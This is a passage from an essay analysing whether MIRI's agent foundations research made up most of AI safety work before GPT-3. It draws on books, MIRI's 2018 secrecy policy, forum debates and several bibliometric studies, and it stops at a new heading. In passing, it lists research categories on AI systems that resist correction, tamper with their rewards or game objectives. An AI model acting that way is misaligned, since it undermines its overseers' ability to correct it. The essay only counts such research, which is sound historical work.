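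Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is an even better counterexample. Christian interviewed many machine-learning researchers and connects biased training data and badly chosen rewards with the long-term problem of getting AI to do what people intend. A reader who started with this book would probably have thought of alignment as a branch of machine learning. But it came out in October 2020, a few months after GPT-3, too late to shape anyone's impression of the field during the growth period.

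These books and features support the claim that MIRI and Yudkowsky were most prominent online and in books about the people who worried about AI, but not the broader claim that MIRI was the face of AI safety. A general reader between 2014 and 2019 was probably at least as likely to have heard of Bostrom as of MIRI or Yudkowsky, and even more likely to have heard of Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings. None of the books before Christian's was mainly about the safety teams at DeepMind or OpenAI.

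### Why laboratory safety work was harder to recognise

Researchers at companies and universities published much of their safety work as machine-learning papers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes how DeepMind and OpenAI researchers trained agents from human judgements of short clips. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions safety, alignment or catastrophe. The abstract presents the problem as one of communicating complex goals to a learning system, then reports how well the method did on Atari games and simulated robots. A reader who did not know why the researchers cared about the problem could easily have taken the paper for ordinary reinforcement learning research.

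Researchers had good reasons to write this way. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences wanted to know whether a method worked, and many in the field found talk of catastrophe embarrassing. Khatchadourian quotes one leading researcher who compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also found that researchers had difficulty taking a middle position in public, partly because *Superintelligence* had polarised the debate. A researcher who wanted colleagues to use a safety technique could avoid that debate by presenting the technique as a solution to a practical problem, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had done.

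Bostrom told Khatchadourian he feared this pragmatic turn would displace concern for the longer term, though it might also bring communities closer together. The turn also makes the field's narrow boundary harder to draw, because when a paper leaves out catastrophic risk, a reader has to know the researchers' motives to decide whether it belongs inside. MIRI's papers rarely posed that problem, since MIRI existed to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

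People in neighbouring fields could still notice technical work. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had long kept some distance from the rationalists. He says he moved closer partly because he found research papers on AI risk interesting and could imagine working on some of the problems himself. This was around the time that Christiano, his former student, left quantum computing for AI safety. Personal connections like this would have helped some academics notice work that the public missed.

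MIRI's fame does not seem to have extended to its theorems. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, and weren't supposed to, because its purpose was to make theorists less confused. He knew of no venue in AI that would publish a result on those grounds, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for them. A commenter on LessWrong later recalled that MIRI had prepared a batch of formal papers for the Puerto Rico conference, in case a field suddenly formed around them, and that hardly anyone read or built on them.

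This weakens one version of the visibility argument. If the typical piece of agent foundations research was a technical note with a few dozen readers, it may have been no more visible than a typical conference paper, even though far more people had heard of MIRI. Outsiders could still have overestimated agent foundations' share of the field if they knew only of MIRI, knew roughly what it did, and assumed that the rest of the field did the same.

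### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that MIRI was the first prominent organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly, at a time when AI researchers routinely posted their papers online. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful at least because others could learn from its consequences.

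MIRI was then pursuing two lines of research. Agent foundations remained "a major focus", and in a newer programme researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. One aim was to find a new basis for optimisation that could replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Soares wanted an alternative that people could understand and direct from the start. He did not expect it to compete with existing methods at tasks like recognising pictures of cats.

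His case for secrecy began with the possibility that insights about alignment would also help people build more powerful AI. He argued that MIRI should spread its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster. But the insights might instead be like probability theory, which can't classify a picture by itself but was central to the development of machine learning. An insight of that kind could speed up dangerous technology many years later, and it is very hard to tell in advance which kind one has found.

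Soares added that researchers who expected to publish had started to avoid whole areas of thought in case they led somewhere dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He also believed that early, half-confused ideas were of little use to outsiders and took a long time to explain. But he expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money, get criticism and help researchers elsewhere. These drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it was less short of money and no longer saw outreach as its particular strength, so being less visible would do it less harm.

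The policy should have reduced MIRI's apparent share of the field's output, which counts against the idea that visibility always favoured theory. It hid theory as well as engineering. Soares, for instance, said he had solved the original version of one problem in the 2014 agenda, on how an agent can trust its successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and said he was no longer spending much time writing papers.

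But MIRI kept its new programme more secret than its work on agent foundations. Soares ruled out sharing the programme's technical details any time soon, while MIRI continued to point readers to recent public work on agent foundations, including a set of exercises and some results it described as relatively small. Because outsiders could see some of the theory and almost none of the engineering, MIRI looked like an institute that did only agent foundations just as it was giving priority to software. This could have made the whole field seem either more theoretical or less, since MIRI published less but what it did publish was more uniformly theoretical.

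Because MIRI published so little, outsiders also had to guess at the reasons. A reviewer who assessed safety organisations for donors in 2019 pointed out that MIRI might simply have found little worth publishing. He also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to potential recruits. A LessWrong commenter replied that few people had checked MIRI's work even when it was public, so less had changed than it seemed.

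### The 2021 exchange about MIRI's attitude to experiments

In 2021, LessWrong users argued about MIRI's reputation after Yudkowsky dismissed most alignment research as fake, pointless or predictable. One alignment researcher objected that Yudkowsky's opinions were so prominent on the site that newcomers concluded nobody was doing valuable work. He had mentored three people who believed they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all. He also reported hearing from machine-learning researchers that people had to begin any conversation about alignment by making clear that they didn't share MIRI's contempt for experiments, or its view that only decision theory and logic were worth doing. He suspected that this was a major reason people hadn't taken alignment seriously.

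A member of MIRI's staff replied that this confused a low opinion of most existing machine-learning work on alignment with a belief that experiments are useless. MIRI had been running its own experiments in private and had spoken well of some outside projects. The first researcher later added a note asking people to read his harsher judgements as impressions, but he said he had honestly believed, with slight caveats, that MIRI held experiments in contempt.

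Others in the discussion thought the misunderstanding was easy to explain. One of them said an outsider could see a large body of public work centred on logic and decision theory, a machine-learning agenda that MIRI had dropped, and a secret project. He knew little more about the project than that it employed Haskell programmers, and for all he knew it was more logic. Another participant accepted that MIRI did not hate all experiments but thought a real disagreement remained, because MIRI expected to learn much less from a typical experiment than most machine-learning researchers did.

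The exchange is weak evidence about the growth period because it took place after GPT-3, and the machine-learning researchers' complaints come second-hand from someone who was frustrated when he wrote. It is better evidence of how MIRI's public record could mislead even people in the field. The MIRI employee conceded that the institute had once put almost all its research effort into agent foundations and related theory, and that it was understandable that people still saw it that way. None of the participants estimated how much of the field's research MIRI had done.

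## Forum posts and preprints: a 2022 study

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected much of what people had written about AI alignment and used software to sort it by subject, to help newcomers find their way around the field. Their results bear on the dominance claim, although they weren't testing it. The largest of their five groups, which they called "alignment foundations", had about 31 percent of the articles.

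The study measures output by counting articles up to March 2022, almost two years after GPT-3. It draws the field's boundary roughly at the narrow definition, because the team left out papers they judged not to be about alignment. They were not very strict, though. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor best known for teaching robots to learn, is among the most prolific authors in the collection, with at least 55 articles.

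### What the team counted

The analysis covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, where researchers publish papers without waiting for peer review. The number of posts is plausible, since the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, gave a total of about two thousand posts by several hundred researchers shortly before the site's third birthday in 2021. The team collected the arXiv papers from a 2020 database of AI safety research, two reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches.

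Kirchner and colleagues also collected material that they left out of this analysis, including 372 reports that were not on arXiv and 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites. Of those items, 479 came from MIRI's site and 10 from DeepMind's safety blog. They used more than 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline. They thought these choices were unlikely to cause a strong bias, since people often repost or announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum.

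That is reasonable for the years after the forum opened, but less so for the formative years before it. Much of the early work on decision theory appeared on LessWrong or a mailing list, and MIRI published many of its technical reports on its own site. The study is therefore poor evidence about the years before 2015 and probably undercounts agent foundations in them.

### How the software sorted them

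The team used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, to turn each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Articles on similar subjects get similar lists. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

Each list is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where related articles lie close together. A standard method called k-means then divides the points into groups. It starts with five provisional centres and assigns every article to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its articles, reassigns the articles, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Each article is placed in exactly one group, even if it belongs partly to two.

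The researchers had to choose the number of groups. More groups always fit the points better, so the usual approach is to stop when adding another barely improves the fit. They settled on five this way but acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. With four or seven groups, the largest group's share could have been quite different.

The researchers named the groups only after the sorting, by looking at who had written the most in each. They then checked the names against the most common words.

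| Cluster | Subject, as the team described it | Articles | Share | Written by the five most prolific authors (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual foundations for alignment | 988 | 31% | 45% |
| Value alignment | Understanding human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | 670 | 21% | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 19% | 13% |
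| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | 18% | 29% |
| AI governance | How humanity can manage the transition to advanced AI | 383 | 12% | 18% |

The clusters add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the 2,845 posts and papers the team said they analysed. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The team downloaded the forum twice, on 21 March 2022 for the analysis and on 4 June for the released version. According to the dataset's documentation, *AI Alignment Research Dataset* (2022), its list of sources describes the June version. The forum grew between March and June, so the later count should be higher. The two downloads could explain the gap only if the team also removed articles in between, such as duplicates.

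Foundations is well short of a majority whether or not the 356 extra articles are counted in its cluster. If all of them were wrongly included there, its share would be 632 of 2,845, or 22 percent. If none were, its share would be 988 of 2,845, or 35 percent.

A larger uncertainty is how well this cluster matches agent foundations. Kirchner and colleagues described the cluster's subject as "deconfusion", MIRI's word for making hard questions clear enough to work on. That covers decision theory and logical uncertainty, but also conceptual writing with little connection to idealised agents. They cautioned that articles in the same cluster may use similar wording without sharing a method or research agenda. Some work on agent foundations may also have been grouped under value alignment. The share of agent foundations was probably below 31 percent, since deconfusion is a broader category, but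 nobody has checked the 988 articles by hand.

### What forum readers and arXiv readers saw

Articles on foundations, values and governance were mostly on the Alignment Forum, while articles on agent and tool alignment were mostly on arXiv. This is the most important result for the visibility argument, because someone who read only one of the two would have had a skewed picture of the field.

In the published totals, the two applied clusters, agent and tool alignment, contain 1,160 articles. If at least half of these were arXiv papers, applied work made up at least 580 of the 707 arXiv papers, or 82 percent. A reader of these papers would have seen mostly applied work, with foundations as a small part of the rest.

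The forum was more mixed. Foundations made up at most 46 percent of its 2,138 posts, and that assumes every article in the foundations cluster was a forum post. The forum must also have carried some applied research, because the applied clusters contained more articles than arXiv did, even if all 356 unexplained articles came from arXiv. Someone who read the whole forum would have found that foundations was the most common subject, but not that it was most of the field.

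Such a reader could still have concluded that the field was mostly theory. The clusters on foundations, values and governance, which the team grouped as theoretical, contain 64 percent of the articles and an even larger share of those on the forum. Some people may have come to believe the dominance claim this way. Most of what they read could have been theoretical, and their only mistake may have been to assume that all the theory was the kind MIRI did.

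Part of the contrast between the two sites could be an artefact of the method. The team acknowledged that differences in format, such as those between an abstract and the opening of a blog post, affect the numbers SPECTER produces. If the software separated articles partly by style, the clusters would differ in where their articles appeared even if their subjects did not. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the lists of prolific authors make sense as groups of people working on similar things. For instance, the four researchers at the top of the agent alignment list, Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, all worked on learning agents at Berkeley.

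In March 2022, members of the same team also surveyed alignment researchers about how they worked. About half of the 22 who responded named the Alignment Forum as their main place for communicating research. The respondents were not a random sample, since people chose whether to answer an online post. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The survey also came too late to show what researchers did before GPT-3. But even in this group, which probably had a higher share of forum users than the field as a whole, about half communicated their research mainly elsewhere.

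### Posts are smaller than papers

The cluster counts give a forum post written in an afternoon the same weight as a paper that took six people a year. This raises agent foundations' share of the count, because so much of that work was posted on the forum.

Nobody knows how many posts a paper is worth, but the weighting could change the result. Suppose, for illustration, that nine-tenths of the foundations articles were posts, that half of the articles in each applied cluster were papers, and that a paper counts as four posts. Foundations would then fall from 31 percent of the output to 23 percent, while agent alignment would rise to 25 percent and tool alignment to 27, so foundations would no longer be the largest of the three.

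The team noted a related bias. Counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about and misses topics that researchers, including MIRI's, keep private because they consider them dangerous.

### A few people wrote much of it

Five authors wrote up to 45 percent of the articles in the foundations cluster. Stuart Armstrong wrote 154, Scott Garrabrant 95, Abram Demski 94, John Wentworth 57 and the pseudonymous "Diffractor" 44. These add up to 444, but some articles are counted more than once because two or more of the five wrote them together.

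Kirchner and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, to compare how unevenly articles were spread among the researchers in each cluster. It is 0 if every researcher has written the same number of articles and approaches 1 if one person in a large group has written them all. For four researchers who have written 1, 1, 1 and 9 articles, it is 0.5. Foundations had the highest value of the five clusters.

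The most prolific author, Armstrong, did not work at MIRI. He spent most of these years at FHI in Oxford and also wrote on other subjects, with 54 articles under value alignment, 22 under agent alignment and 9 under governance. Garrabrant and Demski, who did work at MIRI, wrote at most 19 percent of the foundations cluster between them. Equating this cluster with MIRI would credit MIRI with many other people's work.

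If agent foundations depended on a few prolific writers, its share of the field's researchers was probably smaller than its share of the articles. Forum posts also had fewer authors than papers. Most posts had one, and almost all had fewer than five, while a few of the arXiv papers had more than 60. Some of this difference arose because the forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019. Still, counting each person once would probably increase the applied clusters' share.

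A forum reader would have had little sense of this, since 95 posts take up the same space on the front page whether one person or many people wrote them.

### How the shares changed over time

Kirchner and colleagues found that alignment research grew from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400 by 2022. They charted each cluster's share by year but gave no yearly percentages in the text. They reported that the earliest articles were concentrated in the foundations cluster and that the other subfields emerged later. They concluded that foundations research was "the historical origin of AI alignment research".

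This fits what is known about MIRI's programme in 2013 and 2014, but the posts that Habryka's team imported from MIRI's old forum may exaggerate it. Any of those posts in the sample would add to the foundations cluster in the years before 2018. Papers from those years had to come from the arXiv list, which depended on what bibliography compilers had noticed and considered relevant.

Even if the team was right about the origin, that is weak evidence about later shares, because the early field was so small. If the first 100 articles in the collection were all on foundations, the other 3,101 would still include 888 on foundations, or 29 percent, which is close to the overall figure.

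The overall figure of 31 percent, by contrast, is too low for the years before GPT-3 if foundations' share was falling, because it includes articles from after mid-2020. How much too low depends on the number of those later articles. At 400 a year, the 21 months between GPT-3 and the March 2022 download would account for about 700 forum posts, a third of the total.

Suppose that half of the 3,201 articles date from before GPT-3. Foundations would have been a majority of that half only if more than 800 of its 988 articles were written before GPT-3, leaving fewer than 190 for the later years. This seems unlikely, since researchers were still posting regularly on the subject in 2021, but the published totals don't rule it out. A share of 35 to 45 percent would fit the totals more easily. On this count, foundations was probably the largest line of research before GPT-3 but made up less than half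 of the work.

### The missing arXiv papers

The number of arXiv papers in the team's dataset fell steeply after 2019, while the forum kept growing. The team suspected that the drop came from a gap in their data, because their main source was a 2020 database they had only partly updated.

To find the missing papers, they trained a program to distinguish their 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. The program was moderately accurate. Given one paper of each kind, it would rate the alignment paper higher about three times out of four. They ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those that scored above 75 percent, which added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number. With these included, the apparent decline became growth about as fast as the forum's.

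The team checked that the five original clusters still occupied separate areas when they redrew their map of the field, but they did not sort the new papers into clusters. If none of the new papers were on foundations, that cluster's share would drop from 31 percent to 13. But 13 percent is not a good estimate either, because some of the new papers seemed to fall between foundations and agent alignment, and a program with this error rate must have let in many papers that have little to do with alignment. The program also searched only one section of arXiv, so it would have missed any papers that researchers filed only under machine learning.

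The gap weakens the dominance claim less than one might expect from these numbers. The original list fell short mainly after 2019, so it covered most of the growth period better. Correcting it mostly changes the picture of the field after GPT-3, when applied work was expanding anyway.

Later collections have different gaps. Volunteers have expanded the original one, and *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the page for a later version, lists 14,271 items, including selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and warns that the LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a separate database from 2026. Its compiler started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now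 has close to 4,000 papers. The compiler acknowledges that this method underrepresents blog posts. That would make agent foundations look smaller, while a collection dominated by forum posts makes the field look larger. The database also starts in 2020, too late to cover most of the growth period.

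## Papers counted under a narrow and a wide boundary

Agent foundations can look like a substantial part of AI safety research or almost none of it, depending on which papers one counts. A 2020 bibliography uses the narrow boundary, and a 2025 literature review uses the wide one. Both measure research output, mostly formal papers. Neither has a category for agent foundations, so they give only upper limits on its share.

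### The narrow boundary: a bibliography from 2020

In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel released their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). They wanted to help donors judge the organisations working on TAI safety and to give later surveys of the field a starting list. Kirchner and colleagues took many of the arXiv papers in their count from such a list, so that count is not independent of this one.

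To qualify, a paper had to respond to the problem of making transformative AI go well and contribute something to solving it. It didn't have to mention the problem, since some researchers avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel left out any paper that someone would probably have written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. This test excludes most papers on self-driving cars and many on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), but it generally includes papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI. Agent foundations fits this test well, because few people would have written MIRI's papers if they weren't worried about transformative AI.

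Riedel and Deibel aimed for complete coverage of only one part of the field, the formally written research produced since 2016 by 17 organisations with some focus on safety. This included journal articles, conference papers, books and theses, as well as white papers and manuscripts that nobody had reviewed. They asked the organisations for lists of their publications, and almost all replied. This part of their database had about 360 items. Another 570 or so items were older, less formal or from other organisations, and coverage of these was patchy.

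The database divides research into technical safety and "meta" safety, which includes forecasting, governance and strategy. Technical safety includes decision theory and logical uncertainty as well as topics such as robustness and verification. The published analysis therefore gives no separate share for agent foundations, and the nearest substitute is MIRI's share.

When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally among them, so a paper by four DeepMind researchers and one MIRI researcher would count as half a paper for each organisation. They knew that real contributions were seldom equal but had no practical way to measure them. They charted each organisation's total and didn't state MIRI's figure in the text, but they named Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety.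 If each of these four contributed at least as much as MIRI, MIRI's share was at most a fifth.

MIRI's share of papers is only a rough guide to the share on agent foundations, since people elsewhere also worked on the subject and some of MIRI's own papers were about machine learning. But even if MIRI produced a fifth of the technical papers, all on agent foundations, more than three-eighths of everyone else's papers would also have to be on agent foundations for it to reach a majority. That is implausible because CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the four largest contributors, mostly worked on machine learning. The database does not divide the rest of technical safety by subject, so agent foundations could still have been the largest single line of research.

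### What happens when blog posts count

Riedel and Deibel found that the number of technical papers fell between 2019 and 2020, but only if they left out blog posts and other web content.

| Technical safety items | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

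They could not explain the fall, but the possible causes they listed included the pandemic, papers they had not yet found, and a move by researchers toward blog posts. Meta safety showed no similar drop.

If the last row covers all organisations, 33 technical items in 2019 were web content, about a quarter of the total, and 79 in 2020, about half. The true numbers were much higher. In a comment on the post, Riedel called the selection of web content "pretty random" and counted only 106 Alignment Forum posts among the database's 358 web items, a small fraction of what the forum had published.

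A change in the mix of formats can change agent foundations' share even if researchers' interests stay the same. Suppose agent foundations made up 10 percent of the formal papers and half of the web content in both 2019 and 2020. Its share would stay at 10 percent in a count of formal papers alone. With web content included, its share would rise from 21 percent in 2019 to 30 percent in 2020, only because the database had more posts from 2020.

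By then MIRI no longer published most of its research, so counting only formal papers was especially unfavourable to it. Riedel and Deibel's formal count for 2020 contains no new MIRI research. They dated papers by formal publication, and apart from blog posts, the only MIRI items with a 2020 date were papers that had come out as preprints several years earlier. One was *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares that had been available since at least 2017.

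### The dispute over what the database left out

A machine-learning researcher objected in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the database was "very tilted towards large organizations" such as DeepMind and CHAI. His main example was two 2019 papers whose first author was Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student. The database included a paper on a training method called AugMix but omitted one that introduced a test of how well image classifiers classify corrupted pictures. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the list for its year. He thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He also thought omissions like this were hardest on junior PhD students, many of whom were doing excellent work.

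Riedel replied that the bias was toward safety organisations, not large ones, and that if anything it favoured small organisations, which were more likely to answer emails. Riedel agreed that it was unfair to researchers outside these organisations but had no easy way to track them. Riedel considered Hendrycks's papers borderline at best, because someone would probably have done the same work without any concern about transformative AI. Riedel added the missing papers but expected to drop them at the next review.

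The critic replied that this standard should also exclude about half of the DeepMind papers, since they covered almost identical topics. He thought most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers would fail the test if Riedel applied it strictly, and he suspected the compilers were judging researchers' motives by their organisation's reputation. Riedel was willing to drop most of the DeepMind papers in question.

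A stricter test would make agent foundations look more dominant because it would remove mainly machine-learning papers. If 15 of 100 technical papers were on agent foundations, removing 40 of the other 85 would raise the field's share from 15 to 25 percent. The compilers would have to remove more than 70 to give it a majority. Adding papers by unaffiliated researchers like Hendrycks would lower its share.

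The critic also imagined a small group at MIRI that worked on verification, which uses proofs to show that a system will behave as intended, and got little attention from academics. He expected the database to include the group's papers reliably, even though it had left out some of the university papers that made verification of neural networks a popular subject. Riedel thought this was possible, partly because MIRI would explain the connection to transformative AI, so a non-expert could see it. Riedel preferred to solve the problem by leaving out the imaginary MIRI papers as well.

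A count based on motives is subject to visibility bias. MIRI's motives were easy to recognise, but university researchers with the same concerns often didn't state them, so the count probably missed more of the university work.

### The wide boundary: a review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argued that people had come to identify AI safety too closely with existential risk. To find out what safety researchers had actually studied, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications, for papers up to 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain three things:

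- a term for AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a word connected with some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy"

The search found 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by looking for work related to 11 influential papers, which brought in some preprints. They then screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, or about one in seven.

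They too considered motivation, but only by asking whether a paper stated a clear need for safe AI. The need could be as ordinary as keeping a classifier accurate when some of its training examples are mislabeled. A paper on that problem could easily pass this test and fail Riedel and Deibel's, since people would want accurate classifiers whether or not they worried about transformative AI.

A map of the terms that tended to appear together in titles and abstracts showed four clusters, none of them about decision theory or idealised agents. The largest was about the human and social side of safety, including trust and accountability. The others covered reinforcement learning under safety constraints, classification and other supervised learning, and adversarial attacks.

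Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they addressed:

| Risk | Papers |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers in data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| Misspecified systems | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 |
| Changing data distributions | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 |

The category counts add up to 475, more than the 383 papers, because some papers addressed more than one risk. "Undesirable behaviour", the smallest category, covers about 5 percent of the papers. It includes MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility (how to design an agent that does not resist correction), papers on agents that modify their own code or tamper with their reward signals, and arguments about how to contain a superintelligent AI.

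The category only roughly matches agent foundations. Some of its papers came from researchers outside MIRI and had little to do with MIRI's agenda, while some related work falls under other categories. For example, a 2019 paper on AI systems that develop their own goals during training is listed under control enforcement, though one of its authors worked at MIRI.

A separate classification by method gives a firmer upper limit on agent foundations' share, because it puts each paper in only one category. Mathematical work on the safety of rational agents comes under "theoretical frameworks", which has 24 papers, including many on other subjects. Another 15 papers are philosophical. If all 39 were on agent foundations, the field's share would be 10 percent. The review also lists 34 papers under "theoretical algorithms", which typically come with proofs about properties such as a learning system's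 margin of error. Including these would raise the share to only 19 percent. In contrast, 201 papers, or 52 percent, either developed and tested practical algorithms or trained simulated agents.

More than half of the review's material is from after 2020, so these percentages could understate the earlier role of theory. The yearly totals, which appear to count a paper once for each risk it addressed, rise from 12 in 2015 to 41 in 2019 and 117 in 2023. Including entries from before 2015, the running total was about 66 by the end of 2017 and about 128 by the end of 2019. If all 20 papers on undesirable behaviour were among the entries in both totals, that category's share would be 30 percent by the end of 2017 and 16 percent by the end of 2019. Undesirable behaviour could therefore have been a prominent topic in the early years, but not a majority of the work.

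Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledged that they had not covered LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and that a comprehensive study would. Leaving out forums undercounts agent foundations much more than it undercounts research on topics such as noisy data, which people publish in journals. The search terms also skewed the count against agent foundations. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and it brought in many papers on classification methods. A paper on logical uncertainty might not contain "safe", "robust" or "align" in its title, abstract or keywords.

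In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reported that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with the risk of human extinction. People worried about that risk could still have written a larger share of them. For example, the review includes the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, whose abstract does not mention catastrophe.

### Two other wide counts

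*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) is especially useful because it covers papers from 1985 to 2019, using data gathered in January 2020, so no work from after GPT-3 could affect the result. Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for several safety topics, adjusting the search terms until about 90 percent of the results were relevant.

Interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their outputs, contributed most to the field's growth. Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, was one of the smallest topics. Interruptibility, which Juric and colleagues searched for together with corrigibility, was another. They did not search for decision theory, logical uncertainty or agent foundations. They used "friendly AI", the old name for MIRI's subject, as a search term for AI ethics.

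The study therefore gives no figure for agent foundations, but it shows that even the neighbouring topics with some presence in the academic literature were small. Juric and colleagues suggested that these topics may have looked smaller than they were because some organisations chose not to publish. They also noted that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only in preprints, blog posts and blog comments.

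*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses a map of the world's scientific literature made by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. The map groups papers by citations, so papers can end up together even if they use different words. Toner and Acharya looked for groups with a substantial amount of work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it in advance).

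Toner and Acharya ended up with eight groups containing 15,197 papers. About 6,200 were in the robustness groups, 5,000 in the interpretability groups and 4,000 in the reward learning groups. Judging from samples they read, roughly 12,500 of the papers were relevant to safety. They had particular doubts about reward learning, because much of that work seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to their users.

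None of the eight groups was about agent foundations, but Toner and Acharya weren't looking for it. They also found a ninth group, of 1,268 papers, on AI risks and the future of AI. It mixed philosophical work on AI risk with some technical safety research, and its most cited works included *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Toner and Acharya judged about 41 percent of its papers relevant, or about 520. Even if all of these were on agent foundations, they would make up only about 4 percent of the relevant papers in the nine groups. However, Toner and Acharya considered only groups in which at least half of the papers were about AI, so they could have missed work on decision theory in the map's philosophy or logic groups.

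*How we define AI safety tools*, a guide from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses an even wider boundary. It defines safety research as any research on getting AI systems to do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with minimal harmful side effects. ETO's *AI safety* reports that 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 had an American author and that these made up 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. Most of that period is after GPT-3, but the total gives an idea of how large the field becomes when work is counted regardless of its motive.

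### How far the choice of boundary changes the answer

| Count | Boundary | What it includes | Limit on the share of agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Narrow | Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers to March 2022 | Probably below 31% overall, but higher before GPT-3 |
| Riedel and Deibel | Narrow | Formal papers from 17 organisations, 2016 to 2020 | No direct figure; MIRI had at most 20% of technical papers |
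| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Wide | Mostly peer-reviewed papers to November 2023 | 10%, or 19% on very generous assumptions |
| Toner and Acharya | Wide | Papers in nine citation groups | About 4% of relevant papers, if it was all in the group on AI risks |

Widening the boundary adds thousands of papers, hardly any of them on agent foundations, so agent foundations' share falls. Including forum posts raises the share if a larger proportion of posts than of papers is about agent foundations, as Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest.

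The choice of boundary has by far the larger effect. If all of the roughly 360 formal items from Riedel and Deibel's safety organisations had been on agent foundations, including the ones on governance, agent foundations would make up the whole of the narrow field. It would still make up less than 3 percent of the total once the roughly 12,500 relevant papers in Toner and Acharya's eight groups were added. The two collections cover somewhat different years, but adjusting for dates could not close a gap that large.

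The claim that agent foundations made up most of AI safety research is therefore false under the wide boundary, however one classifies the ambiguous papers. It is very probably false for formal papers under the narrow boundary too, at least from 2016 onward. The claim is most plausible if one uses the narrow boundary and counts a forum post the same as a paper, as Kirchner and colleagues did, but it is probably false even then.

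The weaker claim, that agent foundations was the largest line of research, is plausible if posts are counted. For formal papers under the narrow boundary, it remains open, because settling it would require sorting the technical papers in the database by subject. If the claim means that MIRI was the most productive organisation, it can be rejected for formal papers, since Riedel and Deibel named four larger contributors.

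These counts cover the formative period poorly. Riedel and Deibel tried for complete coverage only from 2016, and the wide review has few papers from before 2015. The counts therefore don't show whether agent foundations made up most of the narrow field's technical research in 2013 and 2014.

Rejecting the dominance claim on the wide counts alone would also be unfair. Many of the researchers in those counts were trying to make classifiers more accurate or robots easier to teach, and may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. Someone who said in 2018 that the field was mostly theory was probably not talking about them. But the wide boundary already had some basis in 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented safe exploration and robustness to changing data as safety problems, and academics were working on both. Anyone who included that paper in the field had reason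 to include at least some of the machine-learning research it built on, and even a few hundred such papers would have outnumbered MIRI's formal output.

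## Money and staff, 2014 to 2020

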